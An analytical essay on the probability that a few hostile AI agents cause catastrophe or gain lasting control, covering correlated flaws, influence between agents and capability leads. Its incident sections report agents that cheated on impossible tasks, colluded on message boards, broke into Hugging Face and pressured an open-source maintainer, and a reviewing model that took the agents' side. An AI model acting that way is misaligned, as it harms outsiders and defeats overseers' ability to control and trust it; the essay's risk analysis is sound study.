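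Sotos also expects ordinary software to increase the number of dangerous people. He calls a program a "savant" if it far exceeds human ability in only one or a few fields. He thinks biology savants will let many more people design a deadly microbe long before any superintelligence exists. Here he comes close to agreeing with the people he criticises, because an obedient AI agent that helps a murderer design a plague counts as hostile in the argument from a few harmful agents, whether or not it is superintelligent.

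### The apocalyptic residual

The probability that an obedient agent is hostile depends largely on who uses it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to think this probability is never zero, which is that some people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He calls these people the *apocalyptic residual*.

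Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He thinks hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city. Any given person has a small chance of wanting to do so, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or mere curiosity, so a large population will include some people who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

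The danger comes from people who are both willing and able to cause harm. Bostrom remarks that it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. For ten such actors, the at-least-one formula gives a chance of 0.001%, which is low because so few actors have the weapon, even though the rate of ill will is the same as before.

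Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and the true rate must depend on how much effort the act takes. Someone who would press a button on impulse might never spend a year in a laboratory with four accomplices. Bostrom also considers tasks that would take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result were one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If it were a microbe that could kill billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, so a few groups are willing to make a long effort. If an AI agent could do the year's work by itself, someone acting on impulse could also cause this harm.

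Bostrom estimates that if a government halved the number of people who would use a new technology to cause mass destruction, perhaps through better mental health care, the risk would fall by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, and so how many people would have to use it before civilisation collapsed. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, and the number needed could be anything from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if more than 4,000 are needed, which happens about 8% of the time, and if one person is enough, the number has to fall to zero.

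### Bengio's poll and the effect of limiting access

The formula in Bengio's poll for experts combines the probabilities of its four statements: affordable superhuman AI (PA), a deliberately catastrophic goal (PB), instructions that make the AI dangerously misaligned (PC) and defences that hold (PD). The risk is then

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part applies the at-least-one formula to two ways an AI could become hostile. Suppose an expert answers 50% for PA, 20% for PB, 50% for PC and 80% for PD. The chance that neither malice nor carelessness produces a hostile AI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the chance that at least one does is 60%. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%.

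Bengio advises calculating each expert's final estimate and then averaging those estimates. Averaging the experts' answers for each statement first can give a different result. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% for PA, PB and PC and 10% for PD, while an optimist gives 10% for the first three and 90% for PD. Their final estimates are about 80% and 0.2%, which average to 40%. Averaging their answers first would give 50% for every statement and a final estimate of only 19%, because it ignores that people who are pessimistic about one statement tend to be pessimistic about the others.

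PB and PC both concern what "someone on Earth" will do, so they depend on how many people have access to such an AI. Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor. Whether this is true depends on the initial value of N × p. The next table again assumes that p is one in a million.

| Agents before and after the restriction | Chance of at least one hostile agent before | Chance after | Reduction |
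|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 1 million to 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | about 630-fold |
| 100 million to 100,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | about 10-fold |
| 10 billion to 10 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |

Bengio's claim is therefore about right while hostile agents are unlikely, but badly wrong once there are enough agents to make several hostile ones almost certain. If a government waits until then, a drastic restriction will reduce the chance of at least one hostile agent far less than it would have earlier. The average number of hostile agents still falls a thousandfold in every row. In the last row it falls from 10,000 to 10. That may make them much easier to stop, but it doesn't help if a single one is enough to cause serious harm.

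The calculation also assumes that the restriction removes hostile and harmless users in equal proportion. A licence that costs money and requires a background check might turn away ordinary customers while a determined criminal uses a stolen copy. If a restriction removes only people who would never have done harm, the chance of at least one hostile agent stays the same, just as it did with the addition of thirty million harmless agents. Screening could also reduce the chance more than the table suggests, if it is good at finding the few people who intend harm. Bengio accepts that rogue organisations might work in secret, though he expects them to have less money and fewer leading scientists. He proposes to apply access limits only to superhuman systems whose developers cannot demonstrate that they are safe, and to let the safe ones help with defence.

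### When everybody means well

A large group can produce a harmful act even if none of its members wants to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. For example, one incautious research team might publish an AI system with biological skills while every other team holds back.

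The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Stuart Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

In the paper's model, the true value of the step is V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative, acting is a mistake, and each agent makes it with probability p, the chance that its error is large enough to outweigh V. The chance that at least one agent acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for hostile agents. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

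When an idea is much worse, it takes a larger group before someone is likely to misjudge it. If V is −3, only about one agent in 740 mistakes the idea for a good one, but among a thousand agents there is a 74% chance that at least one does. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

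An AI agent that causes serious harm through a mistaken judgement of this kind is hostile because of a fault, and well-meaning agents, unlike malicious ones, will accept a remedy. Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which asks each agent to become less willing to act alone when others could take the same step. One way to apply it is by voting. If five agents face a step with a value of −1 and go ahead only when at least three of them approve, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 3%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, reduces the chance to the 16% of a single agent. Agents who cannot communicate can demand a larger apparent benefit before they act, and should demand more the more of them there are. None of these measures would restrain a member of the apocalyptic residual, who has no reason to follow them.

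Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. A rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past, because many advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissidents' successes better than their failures. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential to authority, so that the curse happened to correct for it. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites the objection as a concession that the historical record does not support the paper.

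How much the objection matters for AI depends on the act. The more people who can take a step, the more likely it is that somebody will, even when the step is good and most of them wrongly oppose it. This is a benefit when a laboratory employee is deciding whether to reveal that a company has hidden a safety problem. Informed people disagree about whether the benefits of releasing a powerful model that anyone can copy outweigh the dangers, and a mistake would be very hard to reverse. There is no such disagreement about an attack on a country's hospitals, and no benefit in having more agents who might decide to try it.

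## When agents share flaws or influence one another

The at-least-one formula treats agents as independent, but instances of one model are not. They all run on the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine most of a model's behaviour, so a flaw that training leaves in one instance is present in all of them. The instances differ only in their instructions, their tools, what they read as they work, and the randomness in some of their choices. A flaw may show up in all of these circumstances or in very few.

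Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of being hostile. If the chances are independent, at least one instance is almost certainly hostile, because the probability that none is hostile is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The average number of hostile instances is ten. If instead there is a 1% chance that training has made the model they all run hostile wherever it runs, there is a 99% chance that no instance is hostile and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

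Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. A model might have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes an instance hostile in one situation out of ten. Each instance would still have a 1% chance of being hostile, but there would be either about a hundred hostile instances or none. Or half the risk might come from a flaw in the model and half from something specific to each instance, such as a malicious user.

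| Source of the 1% | Chance of at least one hostile instance | Number of hostile instances, if any | Chance that a second instance is hostile, if one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each instance separately | 99.996% | about 10 | 1% |
| A 10% chance of a flaw that one situation in ten brings out | 10% | about 100 | 10% |
| Half a shared flaw, half each instance separately | about 99% | usually about 5, but all 1,000 in one case out of 200 | about 50% |
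| One flaw shared by all | 1% | 1,000 | 100% |

The average number of hostile instances is about ten in every row. With correlation, the pattern changes from a few hostile instances nearly every time to a great many occasionally.

If a flaw is as common as 1%, there would rarely be exactly one hostile instance among 1,000, whatever the correlation. A lone bad agent fits a much rarer flaw. If each instance independently has a one in 100,000 chance of being hostile, there is a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 is, and a 99.5% chance that a hostile instance is the only one. If instead either all the instances have the flaw or none do, the chance that any is hostile falls to 0.001%, but there is never only one. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any instance is hostile and, for rare flaws, much less likely that exactly one is.

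This both weakens and supports the argument from a few harmful agents. A proponent cannot infer from a small doubt about a model that one of its millions of copies is almost certainly hostile, unless something varies separately from copy to copy. Users do vary separately, which is why the third row still gives 99%. The last column also supports the argument, because it weakens the hope that the other copies will help against a hostile one.

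Correlation also affects what testing can reveal. Testing one instance of a model is as informative as testing a thousand if a flaw makes the model hostile in every situation. But if the flaw appears only in certain situations, even a thousand tests will miss it unless at least one of them creates such a situation.

### Is it safer to use several models?

Suppose that instead of one model running 1,000 instances, ten different models run 100 each, and each model independently has a 1% chance of being hostile in all its instances. The chance of at least one hostile instance rises from 1% to 9.6%, but if there are any, there will nearly always be 100 instead of 1,000. The effect on risk depends on how many hostile instances it takes to do serious harm. If one is enough, using ten models makes the risk almost ten times higher. If it takes 500 working together, five of the ten models would have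 to be hostile at once, which has a chance of about one in 40 million.

Those figures assume that the ten models are independent, but the models may have learned from much of the same text, or developers may have trained one on the output of another. Failures may also be correlated because essential institutions come to depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. If two hospitals run different models on the same cloud service, one outage can still disable both models. Sienicki and Sienicki offer this shared dependence as a reason to study how local errors might spread, and say that it does not establish an existential outcome.

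### Influence after the start

Agents that begin with nothing in common can also become alike by influencing one another. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe. Agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact, and a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to others. Much of the paper concerns threats that they expect but that have not yet been widely observed.

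Influence differs from a shared flaw in one important way. A shared flaw makes hostility less likely to appear at all, while influence leaves the chance of a first hostile agent as it was and adds followers. Suppose each hostile agent wins over R others on average, and each of those wins over R more. As long as R is below 1, one original hostile agent leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

hostile agents on average. With R at 0.5 the total is two, and with R at 0.9 it is ten. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until the hostile agents run out of others to reach or somebody cuts them off. This is the arithmetic of an epidemic, and in an epidemic a small change in the amount of contact can make a very large difference to the outcome.

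### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside evidence about how the agents came to act together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records of their reasoning.

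OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one specified weakness. In perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, that weakness cannot be used, which the makers of the test had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another.

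About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

A few agents started most of this. One opened the main board late on July 8, and within three hours 53 agents had posted on it. On July 10 another posted working credentials for Hugging Face, and early the next day the same agent found a way to read data it should not have been able to reach. After a third agent confirmed and shared the discovery, hundreds stopped what they were doing to take part. In a separate analysis of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began,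 METR found that over 90% quickly joined. In the epidemic formula, R was far above 1.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. They do not seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents, which had already worked out the answers by illegitimate means, could have received full marks by handing them in. Hundreds of agents had the same false belief because they had read the same published paper about the test, which makes this a very clear example of correlated failure.

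They also knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they joined because they expected it to help the whole group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations, though METR did not investigate this. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

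Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents, or 58%, joined the break-in. The share was over 90% among agents already on the message board, and a few per cent at most among all the agents OpenAI launched. None of these figures is the rate at which the model produces attackers, because the agents on the board were mostly those that had been given impossible tasks and had looked for a way round them. Once there, they also urged each other on, so the break-in is statistically closer to one event than to 700. Still, it was not a complete fluke, since researchers at OpenAI told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

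Correlation also weakens the evidence. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose own instances had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### One test, 19 actions

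The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents from seven models had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

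Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such action in 44 runs combined. With so few runs, Mythos 5's true rate under the same conditions could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

Even that range assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not. AISI says that the 19 actions were "not separate incidents" and that most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The agents had no message board, but a public website served the same purpose.

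The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use that access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to break the rules to solve the challenge. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed within them.

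A much larger search gives a different impression of how common such behaviour is. After its models caused incidents during outside tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because the incidents share this set-up error, and most of the other transcripts may never have put the model in a comparable position, four in 9.2 million should not be read as Claude's rate of dangerous behaviour.

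### Why the rates are not rates of catastrophic intent

In September 2026 AISI published results from a new test, this time entirely simulated. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again without the developer's filters, carried out an unrequested attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged by these rates alone, the newer model appears almost five times as dangerous.

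OpenAI's own test gives the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's article on the release, Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48% of the time in that test, and Astra never did. AISI had also measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a figure for Sol there too. Sol therefore has four rates:

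| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's exercise with open internet access | Runs with unsanctioned action against outsiders | 2.9% | Mythos 5, 21% |
| AISI's simulation | Runs with an unrequested attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

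A model that breaks the rules between 3% and 48% of the time, depending on the test, has no single probability of misbehaving to use as p in a formula. Each figure applies to one model in a particular situation, under a particular definition of misconduct. Three of the four tests show a wide gap between Sol and another model, but Astra looks much worse than Sol in one test and much better in another.

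None of the figures measures whether an agent wants to cause a catastrophe. According to Axios, AISI defines cheating as an action that serves the goal of the task but is outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited. The agents in the other tests were also trying to finish a task. An agent that deceives a stranger to pass a hacking exercise has shown, disturbingly, that it will harm outsiders for a trivial goal, but not that it would kill people if it could. By the definitions used here, most of these agents may not have been hostile.

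AISI also could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting on real people and when they believed everything was part of a fictional test. An agent that believes its victim is fictional may behave quite differently when it knows the victim is real. The simulation's figure for Astra may partly reflect skill, since a more capable model can carry out attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail at, or never think of.

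The figures are not an upper limit either, because the testers did not try every situation and, in ordinary use, some people will ask for harm on purpose. In the document released with Astra, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than Sol but concedes that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. In October 2026, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack. Knowing the cause would be more useful than another percentage, because it could help predict which other situations would lead to the same behaviour.

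The incidents are better evidence about whether misconduct is correlated across agents than about how often it happens. Models from two companies misbehaved after facing the same kind of pressure, an apparently impossible task. Once one agent had found a way to break the rules, others used it. A safety estimate that treats each agent as a separate small risk leaves out both facts.

### One bad member in a group

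Experimenters can plant one bad member in a small group of language-model agents and compare that group with others that lack it. Nobody can make this comparison in a real incident, because events can't be repeated with the first bad agent removed.

Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each month they decide how much to take and then talk about it, and the remaining fish multiply. If the agents take too much, the stock collapses and they all lose. In one experiment, a newcomer interested only in its own profit joined four agents that had already settled on a sustainable catch. The newcomer took far more than the others in its first month, and the fish stock was less likely to survive than in groups without a newcomer. But after talking with the others, the newcomer tended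 to reduce its catch until it took about as much as they did.

An agent can also harm its group through errors rather than selfishness. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put an error-prone agent in small teams working on tasks such as programming and translation. The damage depended on the team's structure. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements, a chain in which each agent passed work to the next and a group of equals. Letting members challenge each other's work, or adding an inspector to check their messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

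Larger groups can resist a lone dissenter and still give way to several. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a game in which random pairs try to choose the same name for something. No agent sees the whole group, yet the group comes to agree on one name. The experimenters then added agents that always used a different name. These committed agents had little lasting effect until they made up a certain share of the group, above which the whole group adopted their name. That share varied widely between models, so there is no general percentage of bad agents that a group can safely contain.

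These are mild tests. The experimenters made the bad members greedy, clumsy or stubborn, and none of those members was trying to recruit the others to a plan. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026. Still, the experiments help to explain why contact between agents can either restrain a bad member or spread its behaviour. In GovSim, discussion drew the newcomer towards what the majority was already doing, which happened to be conserving fish. The agents that arrived on the board in July 2026 also followed the majority, which was cheating.

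## How capable a single agent would have to be

How capable a hostile agent has to be depends on the harm, because causing serious harm and gaining lasting control of the world require very different levels of capability.

An agent needs skill in only one field to cause serious harm, as long as damage in that field is much easier to do than to prevent. Bengio points out that even a virus, which has little or no intelligence, could destroy humanity. He also considers an AI that has mastered language but not robotics. It could win the trust of suggestible people or pay others to act for it, and he thinks organised criminals would probably do well-paid jobs without knowing that their client was an AI.

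To take lasting control, an agent would have to overcome everyone who opposed it, including other AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the position it would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination.

This second threshold depends on how capable others are. A single modern frigate could have sunk any fleet of 1800, but it gives no country command of the sea today, because other countries have frigates too. Likewise, an AI system that could have dominated the world of 2020 might be unremarkable in 2030, when armies, banks and rival companies have comparable systems.

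The threshold for serious harm also depends on opponents, but only on those who protect the target. General progress in AI does not raise this threshold. If a hospital runs old software with a known flaw, better AI models make the hospital easier to attack until somebody uses one to repair the flaw. Progress that everyone shares can therefore bring serious harm within reach of more agents without making lasting control any easier.

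It also matters here whether "one agent" means a single instance or a whole model. A single instance of the world's most capable model is no more capable than the other instances, so it cannot surpass everyone unless it improves itself or the others join it. One instance may be enough to cause serious harm, but lasting control is more likely to come from a model whose copies are all hostile, or from a system that its developers have not shared with anyone.

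### A sudden jump

Bengio agrees that many varied safe AI systems should help people counter a rogue one if they are about as intelligent as it is. His main worry is that an algorithmic breakthrough could give one project a system more intelligent than any of them. Apart from the breakthrough, the project would need only the huge training sets and computing resources that developers already have.

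Such an advance could surprise everybody because it requires no new data centre. Rivals can see a data centre under construction and start building their own, but a new algorithm may exist only in the notes of a few researchers. When those researchers first run a system that uses it, defenders have nothing of similar ability, and the researchers may not know what the system can do. If it is hostile, it could pass both thresholds at once. Bengio therefore wants a committee, rather than one person, to decide what to ask such a system in its first tests, much as governments handle nuclear bombs.

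He also explains why a large difference in intelligence would be new. Most people have roughly comparable intellects, so many weaker people can combine against a powerful one, as they do in a democracy. That check might fail against a system far more intelligent than all of them.

Bengio does not claim a jump is certain. He says people and institutions would have a chance to adapt if AI improved slowly enough. Someone who expects gradual progress can agree with him about the danger of a jump and still think no system will get so far ahead. The size of existing leads is therefore important evidence.

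### How far ahead the leaders are

The easiest lead to measure is that of *closed* models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, over *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. It compared the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 with the earlier leaders. The open-weight models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

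The average lag of open-weight models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's researchers say an open-weight model has caught up with an older leader if the leader is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured the lag in hacking alone. AISI tested the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and on long attacks against simulated networks. The lag behind the frontier was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capabilities widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026.

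Two later estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes Firefox and advocates open models. In December, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached the scores of the current open-weight leaders in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Who measured it | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
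|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days, or 177 for the best American model |

The leading companies are even closer to one another. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are within about three points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. Judging by released models, no company has been close to a decisive strategic advantage.

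The true leads are probably larger. Epoch AI's researchers note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap on private tests at almost twice the gap on public ones. Companies also keep some models unreleased. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some encryption, which it had found using unreleased Claude models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. Nobody can use the result to break today's security systems, but comparisons of public models would miss a lead of this kind. The system Bengio worries about is also unreleased.

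Ability in one field can also jump without changing the average much. AISI describes the April 2026 results of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as some of the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing. It does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, rated Kimi K3, a new open-weight leader, significantly below the most recent closed models.

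Whether four months is a large lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's estimate uses METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. By that estimate, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A leader with a lead of L months can therefore complete tasks

2^(L ÷ 5.5)

times as long as its follower can. For a lead of 4.4 months, that is about 1.7 times as long, which is useful but hardly decisive.

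Suppose the leader's AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast, so that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every 17 days. With a lead of 4.4 months, it could then complete tasks 256 times as long as the follower's AI could. The follower would soon close this gap if it could speed up its own research in the same way, but it would have to survive as a serious opponent until then. So someone can believe that progress has been gradual so far and still expect a decisive lead later.

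Even a long technological lead may not be enough for a single agent to take over the world. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and the United States did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not attempt a conquest. A hostile agent might be less restrained, but it would still have to use its better technology to gain control over people and territory before its opponents caught up.

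### What happens as abilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a dangerous ability can spread to more people while the leaders stay ahead. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computing for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance p is therefore

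p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). It also lets developers get better performance from a given budget, so those with the most money reach new levels first (the *performance effect*).

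Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, and a model with a dangerous ability would cost $10 billion to train today. A leading company that spends $1 billion on each model could afford it in two years. A smaller company with $10 million would have to wait six years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 would have to wait 12. By then, the leading company's $1 billion would pay for 100,000 times as much training as the dangerous ability requires.

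With fixed budgets, the smaller company in this example stays four years behind. But Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors have been able to double their spending on training every two years. If the leading company does so, the smaller one is almost six years behind by the twelfth year.

The access effect mainly concerns serious harm. As an ability gets cheaper, more agents could do a given kind of damage, even if no model becomes more hostile. The performance effect mainly concerns lasting control, since newcomers who reach an old level of ability still face leaders with more capable models. The next agent to cause serious harm might therefore run on a cheap, old model, while an agent that could take control would probably have to run on the newest.

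The leaders' advantage shrinks if an ability has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further investment gains the leaders almost nothing and everybody else catches up. A ceiling on hacking ability, for example, would make it harder for one agent to dominate, but defenders could no longer hope to have better systems than their attackers.

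A small lead can matter a lot when only the winner gains. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take profits that a slower one misses. If a struggle for control worked the same way, an agent could win it with only a small lead.

The model's curves illustrate a way of thinking about leads and are not measurements. Its simplest version assumes that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. But a company can publish its AI model's parameters, or a thief can steal them, and then other people get the ability without paying to train it. This is one reason the measured lags are months rather than the years in the example.

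Companies can also publish less about their work. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. When companies keep their algorithms secret, a discovery reaches rivals only if it leaks, an employee changes jobs, or someone else makes it independently. Leads have been small in recent years, but they may grow under those conditions.

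### Do many skills add up to victory?

Some sceptics think that even an AI that excelled on tests in every field would be unable to defeat humanity. Tests measure skills one at a time, but seizing power would be one long operation against opponents who react, and no agent could rehearse it properly. A system trained for office work might also have strange weaknesses at other tasks, and some steps in a takeover would require slow physical experiments, however clever the system was.

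AISI's results give this objection some support. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on long attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan.

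Long plans are hard because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no second chances, completes all of them only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. An agent that has the separate skills but usually fails at the complete operation can therefore begin to succeed after a small gain in reliability. Real agents can often try again, which improves their chances, but failed attempts also warn their opponents.

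People who worry about an AI takeover reply that developers are training AI for most of the skills a takeover would require. Companies want systems that can plan strategy, negotiate, write software, do research and run large organisations. General-purpose models have also tended to improve at many of these tasks together, unlike a person who specialises in one.

This reply makes it more plausible that an AI will one day be able to carry out a very long and complicated plan, but it does not show that one agent will do so better than everybody else. If many companies and governments have systems with the same broad skills, those skills give the hostile agent no advantage. A claim about lasting control, unlike a claim about serious harm, therefore needs an additional premise, such as a sudden jump in capability, a self-reinforcing lead, or a flaw that turns many systems against people at the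 same time.

### Why hostile people have rarely caused a catastrophe

Many people already want to do terrible harm, but very few have managed it on a large scale. Large-scale harm takes intent, skill and means, which seldom come together in one person.

Take the 8,000 or so people who, by Bostrom's guess, would want to destroy a city. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them has the necessary skill, and that one in 100 of those who have it can also get the materials. The expected number of people with all three is then

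8,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.008

which means a chance of less than 1% that even one such person exists. If AI gave the skill to all 8,000, the expected number would be 80.

Those fractions are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three things are unrelated, which may be wrong. By the time people are experts in microbiology, most have colleagues and a career to lose, which may make them less likely than others to want a catastrophe. If so, AI that supplied the skill without the years of training would remove this protection as well.

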